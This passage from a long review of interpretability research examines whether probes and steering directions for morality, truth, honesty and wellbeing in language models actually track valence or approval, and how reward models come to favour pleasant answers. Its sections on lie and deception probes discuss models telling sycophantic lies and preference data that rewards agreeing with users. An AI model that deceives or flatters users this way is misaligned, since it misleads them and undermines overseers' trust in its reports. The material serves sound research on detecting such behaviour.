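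The features that sparse autoencoders find in hidden states gave a different result from the heads. Liga and colleagues examined 14 autoencoders, covering seven of the models, and found features in each one that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones.

Most of these features responded to the last word of the prompt. They were 70% to 99% as active for a phrase about the harvest ending in "is morally" as for moral phrases with the same ending. Removing "morally" from a moral phrase reduced their activity to between 1% and 33% of its previous level.

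In the ten autoencoders from deeper layers, median activity on moral phrases was 79% as high when the sentence ended with "ethically" as when it ended with "morally". The figure was 50% for "socially" and 31% for "logically". Starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" gave only 18%, hardly more than the 16% without any cue. Someone who had compared only moral and neutral prompts could easily have called these "moral features".

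The autoencoders may also have missed features that really do respond to moral content. Liga and colleagues measured how well each one reproduced the difference between the two versions of a pair:

R² = 1 − ‖d − d̂‖² / ‖d‖²,

where d is the difference between the two hidden states and d̂ is the difference between the rebuilt ones. An autoencoder that rebuilt both versions identically would score 0. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 scored below 0, so their account of what had changed was worse than no account at all.

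### What the models know about the standard

Although the models use the same heads for every standard, they can distinguish between the standards. Liga and colleagues ended each phrase with "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words such as "morality", "manners" and "evidence". After five example sentences, the models gave the annotators' standard the highest probability for 81% to 92% of prompts, where chance is 20%. Without the examples, the figure was 54% to 76%.

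When the prompt asked only for a verdict, without the word "morally", a linear classifier could still identify the standard from the output of the ten shared heads, with a median accuracy of 83%. It was equally accurate with ten random heads, so information about the standard is widespread in the model. The shared heads' output contains this information, but the heads contribute the same share of the verdict whichever standard applies.

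Moral phrases tend to be about different subjects from phrases about manners, so the classifier could have learned to recognise subjects instead of standards. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote "twins", pairs of phrases that differ only in who bears the consequence. For example, one phrase is about driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and its twin is about driving off without fastening your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs gave the moral phrase the higher moral score in about 90% of twins. This makes subject matter an unlikely explanation, though the classifier may recognise some moral phrases just because they mention another person.

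The researchers tested whether identifying a matter as moral affects a model's verdict. In the eight models with up to three billion parameters, they estimated which direction makes moral words more likely as the next word, then removed it from the hidden state or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight models, this weakened the preference for the better version in moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and had less effect or none on other pairs.

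A few hundred neurons seemed to have a similar role, but the twins suggest that they mostly reflect the kind of situation, such as a dangerous car journey, and not whether the issue is a moral one. When the prompt left out "morally", removing these neurons weakened moral verdicts by 5% to 9% in four Llama models and barely affected the others. But in the twins, removing them from Llama 3.2 1B weakened the verdict almost as much when the harm fell on the person acting (5.4%) as when it fell on someone else (5.9%).

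### Directions for different kinds of morality

Other researchers have looked for divisions within morality. According to moral foundations theory, people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (purity). In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a difference-in-means direction for each concern in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each direction, they compared about 200 short scenarios involving that concern with a similar number about breaches of social convention.

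In all seven base models, Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about a foundation scored higher along its direction than other posts did. Training on ordinary text is therefore enough to produce some of this structure. The separation was modest, with median AUCs ranging from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority.

Even these figures are favorable estimates, because each comes from the direction's best layer, chosen only from layers where the posts fell on the expected side. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the order was reversed in 33% of layers on average.

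Some of the five directions were also more distinct than others. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in every model, at most 0.27 standard deviations apart. Sanctity was distinct from the other four in 12 of the 14 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. Yu and colleagues describe three rough groups: care, sanctity, and a cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority. This supports some division within morality, but not into five separate parts.

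To check whether the directions might only reflect tone, the researchers scored the scenarios with VADER, a program that rates sentiment using a word list and rules. On its scale from −1 to 1, loyalty averaged 0.21, authority −0.19 and social convention 0.01, so the moral scenarios weren't uniformly worded more negatively. But a word list can miss how serious an act is, since a calm sentence about betraying a friend may contain no negative words.

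Steering changed how the models answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, adding a foundation's direction raised the score for that foundation roughly in proportion to the amount added. A direction that made the model agree with every item would also raise that score, so the increase is evidence of a specific moral concern only if the scores for the other foundations rise less.

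Reblitz-Richardson found an average cosine of 0.26 among six moral directions, compared with 0.013 for non-moral concepts. The moral directions therefore share something that unrelated concepts don't. But Reblitz-Richardson built them by comparing moral sentences with neutral ones, and leaves open the possibility that they share emotional intensity rather than morality. Rebuilding the directions with sentences about illness and accidents in place of the neutral ones would help to decide. If the shared part came from emotion, the average cosine should fall towards 0.013.

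Noise also makes the 0.26 hard to interpret, because the six directions could overlap more than they seem to. If each estimated direction had a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, and the errors were unrelated, a true cosine of 0.41 would appear as 0.8² × 0.41 = 0.26.

Reblitz-Richardson also examined 300 dilemmas that set one moral foundation against another. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. The directions for the two foundations in conflict explained 2.7 times as much of a dilemma's direction as a mismatched pair did. They still left most of it unexplained, so the model's representation of a conflict isn't just a combination of its representations of the two foundations.

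### Rules, consequences and verdicts

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, separated the verdict from the kind of reasoning a question invites. Half of the questions asked whether an action was acceptable given a social rule, and the other half asked whether it was acceptable given the outcomes for those involved. Each half contained equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable actions. Shi then trained one probe to detect whether a question was about rules or outcomes, and another to detect the verdict.

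In Qwen2.5 7B, scores from the style probe correlated at 0.90 with the style and 0.03 with the verdict. Scores from the verdict probe correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the style. Llama and Mistral models gave similar results.

The balanced design helps produce this separation because styles and verdicts were uncorrelated in the data. A perfect style probe would therefore have zero correlation with the verdict, and a probe with a 0.90 correlation with style can have a correlation of at most √(1 − 0.90²) = 0.44 with the verdict. The results show only that a probe can detect style and verdict separately.

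The style probe may also be detecting little more than wording. It was perfect on questions that used the original templates, but so was a simple count of words. On questions with new wording, the probe got 19 of 32 right (59.4%), and guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time. Searching for hand-picked keywords got 75% right.

Steering along the style direction nevertheless changed the verdicts. For acceptable actions in rule-framed questions, it multiplied the odds of an "acceptable" answer by about 7.6. At a lower strength, its average effect was more than twice that of either of two random directions. A property can therefore influence the model's verdict even if a probe can read it separately from the verdict.

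One of Shi's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. When questions about acceptable actions were framed in terms of consequences, steering moved the average score towards "unacceptable", yet accuracy rose from 18% to 32%, which means the model must have answered "acceptable" more often. The score and accuracy figures may come from steering in opposite directions.

### One shared verdict, separately stored topic

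Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each comparison cancels out. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for the verdict and one for whether the topic is moral:

| | Good version | Bad version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral phrase | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Etiquette phrase | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Two findings correctly describe these four points. Subtracting the bad version from the good one gives (2, 0) in both the moral and etiquette rows, so the two kinds of judgment appear to use the same direction. Subtracting the etiquette average from the moral average gives (0, 1), which is at right angles to the good-bad direction and looks like a separate moral direction.

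The real comparisons are less tidy, but they differ in a similar way:

| Comparison | Mostly cancels | Keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Better and worse versions of a phrase (Liga and colleagues) | topic | verdict |
| Moral violations and breaches of convention (Yu and colleagues) | verdict, since both are bad | topic and seriousness |
| Moral and neutral sentences (Reblitz-Richardson) | sentence length and structure | moral topic and possibly emotion |
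| Rule-framed and consequence-framed questions (Shi) | scenario and verdict | wording of the question |

The directions that Liga and colleagues calculated fit this account. The good–bad direction from moral pairs had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94 with the one from other norms. In all 14 models, adding a combined direction changed how the model evaluated every kind of phrase. Directions for different moral topics overlap much less, with an average cosine of 0.26.

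However, topic and verdict aren't fully independent. Liga and colleagues calculated a direction from other-norm phrases to moral ones. Adding it made the models more likely to call something a moral matter, but it also lowered their evaluation of every kind of phrase. When the prompt didn't contain "morally", the drop was 5% to 51% of the usual gap between good and bad versions. The cosine between this direction and the good–bad direction ranged from −0.01 to −0.47.

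A small change to the example reproduces this overlap. Suppose moral phrases are more negative on average, so their two points are (0.6, 1) and (−1.4, 1). The difference between good and bad is still (2, 0), but the topic direction becomes (−0.4, 1). Its cosine with the verdict direction is −0.37, so a probe for moral topics would partly detect bad things.

The example doesn't explain why moral verdicts fell by 2% to 11% when the researchers removed the information about the standard. In the example, setting the second number to zero would leave the gap between good and bad unchanged. In the real models, then, information that a matter is moral must make the verdict slightly stronger.

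A single shared verdict also isn't enough when standards conflict. Interrupting a speaker to warn of a fire is impolite but morally right, so a model has to answer "is it polite?" and "is it right?" differently. The 227 pairs don't test this because each involved mainly one standard. The largest models Cho and colleagues tested kept morality and grammar almost completely apart, so they must either form more than one verdict or use the standard to select which considerations count. Patching the shared heads in phrases where manners and morals disagree, once with "socially" in the prompt and once with "morally", could show which they do.

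## What probes for truth, welfare and morality pick up, and how to correct them

If a model uses much the same good–bad direction for many kinds of judgment, a probe trained on moral examples can learn valence instead of morality. That probe can do well on ordinary tests but fail on the cases where a moral probe would be most useful, such as a right act that hurts someone.

### How a moral probe becomes a valence probe

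Suppose that each hidden state is

h = m·a + 3v·b,

where m is 1 for a right act and −1 for a wrong one, and v is 1 for something pleasant and −1 for something unpleasant. The unit vectors a and b are at right angles, so the model stores the two properties separately, but valence moves the hidden state three times as far. Half the texts are about right acts and half are pleasant, and m and v correlate at 0.8, which means that they agree in 90% of texts.

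Among the right acts, v averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so their average hidden state is a + 2.4b. The average for the wrong acts is −a − 2.4b. The difference in means therefore points along a + 2.4b, which has length √(1 + 2.4²) = 2.6. Its cosine with the valence direction is 2.4/2.6 = 0.92, and its cosine with the moral direction is 1/2.6 = 0.38.

| Case | Share of texts | Hidden state | Score along a + 2.4b |
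|---|---|---|---|
| Right and pleasant | 45% | a + 3b | 8.2 |
| Right but unpleasant | 5% | a − 3b | −6.2 |
| Wrong but pleasant | 5% | −a + 3b | 6.2 |
| Wrong and unpleasant | 45% | −a − 3b | −8.2 |

The probe classifies 90% of the texts correctly and misclassifies the rest. Testing it on new texts with the same correlation doesn't reveal the problem, because it will be 90% accurate on those too.

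A much weaker correlation is enough to cause the error. With a correlation of ρ, the direction is a + 3ρb, and the right but unpleasant case scores 1 − 9ρ, which is negative when ρ exceeds about 0.11.

Some classifiers, such as linear discriminant analysis, can partly correct for this by giving less weight to directions that vary a lot within each class. Suppose we add random noise with a variance of 0.25 in each direction. The method then gives a weight of 4 to the moral direction and 0.69 to valence, so the right but unpleasant case scores 4 − 3 × 0.69 = 1.9 and is classified correctly. If the noise has a variance of 1, the weights are 1 and 0.57, and the case scores −0.7 and is misclassified. The method gets these cases right only when the moral signal is clear enough to classify them without using valence.

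Methods that work without labels have a worse problem, because they tend to pick out the directions with the most variance. In the example, the variance is 9 along b and 1 along a. Even if morality and valence were uncorrelated, the first principal component would be valence, which accounts for 90% of the variance.

### Looking for truth without labels

The best-known attempt to find truth without labels is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted a way to read what a model knows even when people can't check the answer. The method has four steps:

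1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the hidden state for each version. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last.
3. Use a linear probe to turn each hidden state into a probability that the answer is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".
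4. Adjust the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for an answer and its opposite. The second is small when the probe is confident. For example, if p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Across ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy stayed above 80%.

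Two of the ten datasets are film and product reviews, and the question is whether each review is positive. "Positive" is the right answer exactly when the review is positive, so a probe that detects sentiment would look like a truth probe. The other eight datasets have this problem less directly, if at all.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss isn't specific to truth. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has more than 20 words. A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for long questions, and the reverse for short ones, has a loss of zero. The proof shows only that such probes satisfy the loss, not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind:

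- They added "Banana" to the end of half the film review prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes from contrast-consistent search had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.
- They added a sentence saying that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.
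- They showed the model examples in which Alice classified texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer. Probes based on principal components were mostly unaffected.
- On questions that invite common misconceptions, telling the model to interpret each question literally made the probes more accurate, although this shouldn't change what the model knows.

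Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the second experiment could have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer, rather than representing her opinion.

They also found that contrast-consistent search and the first principal component made similar predictions. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explained why in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. A probe is confident and consistent when the "Yes" and "No" states lie far from zero on opposite sides along its direction. The difference between the two states then also has a large variance along that direction. The loss therefore favours directions with high variance, and the first principal component is the direction with the highest variance.

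To correct the probes, Laurito and colleagues averaged the two hidden states in each pair, grouped similar averages into clusters, and normalised each cluster separately. With random words added to the prompts, this method raised accuracy in Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77 for contrast-consistent search and from 0.51 to 0.81 for the first component. With Alice's opinion added, contrast-consistent search improved from 0.56 to 0.77, but the first component barely changed. The method didn't make the probes less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

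Their results also suggest that the original problem was less severe than it seemed. In Mistral-7B, only a few probes learned Alice's opinion, and the experiment about companies didn't replicate in any of the three models tested.

The correction relies on the average of each pair containing no information about the right answer, which may not hold for reviews. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, every review in a cluster would have the same right answer, and subtracting the cluster's average would remove that answer. The improvement in accuracy suggests that this mostly didn't happen.

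### Lie detectors trained with labels

Even when trained with labels, a probe can still learn something else that correlates with truth in its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception. They had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They placed a true answer and the character's false one after the same character prompt, so the probe couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart.

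They also built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples make the false answer more probable than the true one. In the belief test, the model plays someone who privately believes the false answer. In the compliance test, the user asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The probe has to rank "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, above "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

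The table gives AUCs for four of the earlier probes and a new one in Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the probe learned from | Character prompts | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
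| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The new probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, every earlier probe scored below chance except one that gave inverted results throughout. The probe with an AUC of 0.032 almost always ranked wrong answers that followed the instructions as more truthful than right answers that didn't. Users want their instructions followed, so compliance is close to approval, and these probes mixed approval with correctness.

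The new probe was trained on the same kinds of statements as the one in the first row, plus questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because its training data separated truth from compliance and likelihood. The improvement on character prompts, from 0.885 to 0.976, is better evidence that the change helped.

None of the three tests involved sentiment. Sentiment is unlikely to affect a probe trained on statements about where cities are, but it could affect one trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, because "honest" and "dishonest" express moral approval and disapproval.

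Deception probes also react to falsehoods that deceive no one. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research that attributes human-like motives to models, describes a test of published probes on harmless material. The probes often gave false alarms when a model was sarcastic, gave wrong answers as part of a game, or translated someone else's deceptive line.

A probe that gives backwards answers can also mislead researchers about what a model represents. If researchers train a probe only on contexts where the model answers honestly, the true answer always matches the model's answer, so the probe can learn to track either one. When the model later lies, a probe that tracks the model's answer scores below chance on truth, even if the model still represents the truth elsewhere. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends training truth probes on honest and deceptive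 contexts together.

### Factual truth, moral rightness and hidden feelings

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth work on other kinds. The statements covered definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. The ethical statements came from the ETHICS benchmark and included "I told the jury the correct information" as an example of acceptable conduct. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, so a direction that separates true facts from false ones also separated acceptable from unacceptable conduct.

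The models may have a general representation of truth that extends to ethics. But people approve of both true statements and good deeds, so a general good–bad direction could produce the same result. Testing the factual probes on good and bad luck would help distinguish these explanations. Finding a wallet and losing one are equally believable, so a truth probe should give them similar scores.

These probes did barely better than chance, with AUCs of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to match a user's stated belief. Probes trained on every kind of lie together worked well. Preference training may have made sycophancy harder to detect, since probes for the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

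Ying and colleagues also found a better way to predict whether a probe will work on another dataset. The ordinary cosine between two probes' directions explained 56% of the differences in performance, while a version weighted by the variance of the test data explained 98%:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √[(w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores. In the earlier example, the moral and valence directions have a cosine of zero, but scores along them correlate at 0.8. Researchers therefore can't show that a moral probe is free of valence just by finding that its direction is at right angles to valence.

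The clearest test of sentiment uses lies told by people. *lie detection and language models*, by the blogger philosophybear, uses an existing database in which 80 volunteers each described someone they liked and someone they disliked. They described each person once truthfully and once pretending to feel the opposite, so each expressed feeling appears in both truthful and false descriptions. Probes on the hidden states of Ministral-3-8B, one for positive descriptions and one for negative, correctly classified 74.8% of the descriptions as truthful or false. People who watched videos of the speakers classified 51.8% correctly.

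When the blogger applied the probe for one kind of description to the other, it did significantly worse than chance. The descriptions seemed to lie along a single line from positive to negative. Suppose that true praise sits at 3, false praise at 1, false criticism at −1 and true criticism at −3. A probe trained on praise learns that a higher score means the speaker is honest. Among the criticisms, a higher score means the speaker is lying, so the probe tends to label honest criticism as lying and false criticism as honest. The probes had detected how the speakers really felt rather than whether they were honest. Without the crossed design, the first result would have looked like lie detection.

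### The claim about human wellbeing

Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) reported in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* that a single component of an OpenAI embedding model could identify which of two situations was better for people in 73.7% of pairs. BERT-large, an older language model, reached 74.6% after training on the labelled data. Freire and colleagues concluded that language models develop "implicit representations of human utility".

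The labels came from the part of ETHICS about utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise wellbeing, but they record which of two situations people considered more pleasant. In one pair, someone buys a new toothbrush and its bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums. A component that represented only pleasantness would do well on these labels. Representing wellbeing as something distinct from pleasantness would not improve a component's score, and would lower it whenever the two conflicted.

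The method also made pleasantness prominent. For each pair of situations, Freire and colleagues subtracted one hidden state from the other before finding the first component. The toothbrush appears in both situations, so subtraction mostly cancels it and leaves whatever makes one situation better than the other. Four of the seven prompt templates also mentioned pleasantness, as in "How pleasant is the following scenario?". Labels played a small part, determining which end of the component counted as better.

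The 73.7% is the best result from a search over 14 models and several templates. With about 5,000 test pairs, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the result. The search could still have made the comparison with BERT look slightly closer than it was.

The result is good evidence that the leading component of these comparisons tracks pleasantness. To test whether it tracks wellbeing, researchers would need people to rate both how pleasant each situation is and how good it is for the person's life. Some of the situations should be ones where the two ratings differ, such as painful physiotherapy or an enjoyable night of heavy drinking. Researchers should also compare the component with a simple sentiment word list, which could get the toothbrush pair right from the words "soft" and "hurt".

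### Crossed designs and matched frames

The most direct correction is to balance the training texts so that each combination of right or wrong and pleasant or unpleasant appears equally often. Then m and v no longer correlate, and the difference in means in the example points exactly along a. The balance has to be close, because the probe fails once the correlation exceeds 0.11. If researchers chose 100 texts at random from a population with no correlation, the correlation in their sample would exceed 0.11 about 13% of the time. It is therefore better to fix the number of texts in each combination.

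Balancing takes effort, because it is harder to write about acts that are right but unpleasant without changing something else. It also removes only the confounds the researchers thought of. In the sentences Cho and colleagues wrote, for example, morality is still correlated with pleasantness.

Matched frames put every text into the same sentence structure, with the same final words. They are necessary because a supposed moral feature can respond to the word "morally" alone. The comparison texts need matching too, because sharing one set of neutral texts can make directions for unrelated topics overlap. Suppose we build six directions by subtracting the average activation for one set of neutral texts from the average for each of six unrelated topics. If all seven averages are unit vectors at right angles, any two of these directions have a dot product of 1 and lengths of √2, so the shared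 neutral average alone gives them a cosine of 0.5.

Reblitz-Richardson avoided this by giving each moral concern its own matched neutral sentences, and built six non-moral directions the same way. Sentiment was one of the six, but the others included tense and topic, so their near-zero overlap can't rule out valence as what the moral directions share. Ruling it out would require several matched emotional concepts, a control that Reblitz-Richardson mentions but did not run.

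### Choosing the probe on separate data

Researchers usually try many layers, prompts and token positions, so the best result on the test data partly reflects luck. The choice of prompt can matter more than the training data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the system prompt used to build a deception probe explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.5% for the training dataset. Researchers should choose the layer, prompt and token position on separate data, then run the probe on the test data once.

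This prevents an inflated score but doesn't remove a confound that is also in the selection data. In the example, valence predicts the label with 90% accuracy on any dataset with the same correlation, so a researcher who picks the most accurate layer may pick the one where valence is clearest. The selection data should therefore be balanced too.

### Removing valence from the hidden states

Researchers can also try to remove valence from the hidden states instead of changing the texts. If they knew the true valence direction b in the example, they could subtract each hidden state's projection onto b, which would leave only the moral signal, m·a.

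In practice, they have to estimate the direction from data, and the correlation contaminates this estimate too. The difference in means between pleasant and unpleasant texts points along 0.8a + 3b. After removing this direction, the only score left is

(3m − 2.4v)/3.1.

For the 90% of texts where morality and valence agree, this score has a size of 0.6/3.1 = 0.19, compared with 1 along the true moral direction, so removing valence also removes most of the moral signal. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy on these texts falls from 98% to 65%.

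*LEACE* (2023) describes a more precise method, least-squares concept erasure. Its starting point is a proof that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at a label exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. The method makes the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

μ is the average hidden state, and W is a whitening matrix, which equalises the variance in every direction. P picks out the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling before the subtraction. Because of the rescaling, the projection is usually oblique rather than orthogonal.

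Removing a difference in means by ordinary projection also makes the averages equal, but it usually changes the hidden states more than necessary. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods coincide when the data has a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. Language models' hidden states are far from meeting these conditions, especially when they contain massive activations.

The theorem also helps explain why removing a valence axis from Qwen3-4B barely affected a retrained sentiment probe. That axis came from nine emotional stories, so removing it didn't make the averages for positive and negative film reviews equal. If the researchers had removed the difference between those averages, no linear probe could have done better than a constant guess on the reviews used to calculate that difference. The guarantee doesn't cover new reviews, and it doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers,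 which may still detect sentiment.

### Why removing a real correlation can damage both concepts

Least-squares erasure doesn't recover any more of the moral signal in the two-dimensional example, because only one dimension remains once valence is linearly unreadable, and it gives the same score as before, apart from scale. Whatever the method, if morality and valence correlate at 0.8, a score uncorrelated with valence can correlate with morality at no more than √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

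The erasure is also incomplete. Among the right acts, the pleasant ones now score 0.19 and the unpleasant ones 1.74, so they are still easy to tell apart. A linear probe fails to separate pleasant from unpleasant across all the texts together because the wrong acts show the opposite pattern, and the differences cancel in the average.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. When two yes-or-no labels are associated, no method can keep a linear signal for one while making the other linearly unreadable both overall and within each class of the first. They proposed instead to equalise the second label's two averages within each class of the first. In the example, this means comparing pleasant and unpleasant texts about right acts, then doing the same for wrong acts. Both differences are 6b, so the method removes exactly b and leaves the full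 moral signal.

Valence remains predictable after the correction because right acts are usually pleasant. He and colleagues calculate how well one label alone predicts another. In the example, this gives an AUC of 0.5 + 0.8/2 = 0.9, so a valence probe that scores 0.9 after the correction is not evidence that the correction failed.

One test of the method used chest X-rays. The goal was to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the images useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with such a tube. Ordinary erasure made the diagnosis less accurate, and the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Erasure within each diagnosis restored most of the lost accuracy and left about as much information about the tube as ordinary erasure did. The test used image models, so the method still needs testing on moral texts. It also requires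 texts in all four combinations of right or wrong and pleasant or unpleasant, so right but unpleasant examples are still needed.

Whitening can be a correction by itself, but it lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20% in Kozlowski and colleagues' work. People rate a word as kind partly because of its general goodness, and whitening shrinks the directions that carry general goodness. Whitening also stretches directions with little variance, so some of the loss could come from amplified noise. For example, it would shrink a direction with a variance of 9 by a factor of 3 and stretch one with a variance of 0.01 by a factor of 10.

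Miron's objection to removing evaluation from human ratings applies here too, because the overlap between morality and valence is part of both concepts. Cruelty is unpleasant partly because it is wrong, and it is often wrong because of the suffering it causes. Removing everything the two share can leave a "moral" score that doesn't reflect suffering and a "valence" score that doesn't reflect cruelty. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on the use, as it does when reversing a morality direction to improve price estimates.

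### A test for a "moral" or "honesty" direction

Anyone who claims to have found such a direction can check it in six steps:

1. List the alternatives. For a moral direction, these include valence, approval and the word "morally". For an honesty direction, they include likelihood, compliance, the beliefs of a character and valence.
2. Write equal numbers of texts for every combination of the property and each alternative, using the same sentence structure. Ask people to rate the properties separately. The table gives examples for valence.

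| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Throwing a party for a lonely neighbour | Telling a patient that the cancer has spread |
| Wrong | Enjoying a cruise paid for with stolen savings | Mocking a crying child |
| True | Vaccination wiped out smallpox. | The Black Death killed millions of people. |
| False | One pill cures every cancer. | The first moon landing killed its whole crew. |

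3. Calculate the direction and choose the layer, prompt and token position on one part of the data. Then test once on another part, with different subjects and wording.
4. Measure how often the direction ranks a right but unpleasant text above a wrong but pleasant one. A moral direction should have an AUC near 1, while a valence direction will have one near 0. For honesty, compare unpleasant truths with pleasant falsehoods.
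5. Build a valence direction from the same number of texts and run it through the same tests, along with a sentiment word list. Report the correlation between the two directions' scores as well as the cosine.
6. Steer with the direction and measure unrelated judgments as well as the intended one. The direction for moral topics that Liga and colleagues tested raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points, as its name would suggest, but it also made verdicts harsher.

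## What reward models reward when good answers are also pleasant

Like a moral probe, a reward model can learn to score answers by how pleasant they are if good answers also tend to be pleasant. This has larger consequences in a reward model, because developers train other models to produce whatever it scores highly.

### How a reward model learns

Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, the reward r. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The reward model's probability that answer A beats answer B is

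P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88% for the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made more probable. Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so adding 10 points to every answer to one prompt would not change the probabilities.

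In the simplest version, the new layer computes the reward as r = w·h, where h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights that start at zero. Each pair then moves w in the direction of the preferred answer's hidden state minus the rejected answer's. At the start every pair counts equally, so the first step over the whole dataset points along the average difference between the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers. This difference-in-means direction gives the most weight to whatever differs most in the hidden states.

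Suppose the two answers in each pair differ by 1 unit along a correctness direction and by 3 units along a pleasantness direction at right angles to it. People prefer the correct answer in 80% of pairs and, independently, the pleasanter one in 60%. On average, the preferred answer is then ahead of the rejected one by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 along correctness and 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6 along pleasantness. If a reward model weights each direction by this average difference, being correct adds 0.6 to an answer's lead and being pleasanter adds 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The model therefore gives a pleasant mistake a higher score than an unpleasant truth, even though correctness influenced people's choices much more.

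Longer training fixes this. The weights settle where being correct adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to the score and being pleasanter adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so a correct but unpleasant answer scores higher than a pleasant but wrong one. The strong direction is therefore a risk mainly when training is short, or when correct answers are nearly always the pleasanter ones, so few pairs show which quality people wanted. Real reward models also adjust their earlier layers, which could make the problem better or worse.

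The remaining 0.41, by contrast, reflects a real preference for pleasant answers among the people in the example. The model has learned this preference accurately, so more training on the same data won't remove it.

### How much pleasanter preferred answers are

In real preference data, preferred and rejected answers seem to differ little in tone. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found slightly more joy and love in preferred answers and slightly more anger in rejected ones, but a sentiment score alone barely separated the two. A reward model that relied only on sentiment would therefore predict such data badly.

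Agreement with the user differs somewhat more. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to place answers on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points. Crowdworkers made the choices in HH-RLHF, members of the public in Chatbot Arena, and annotators from five countries in Community Alignment.

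| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

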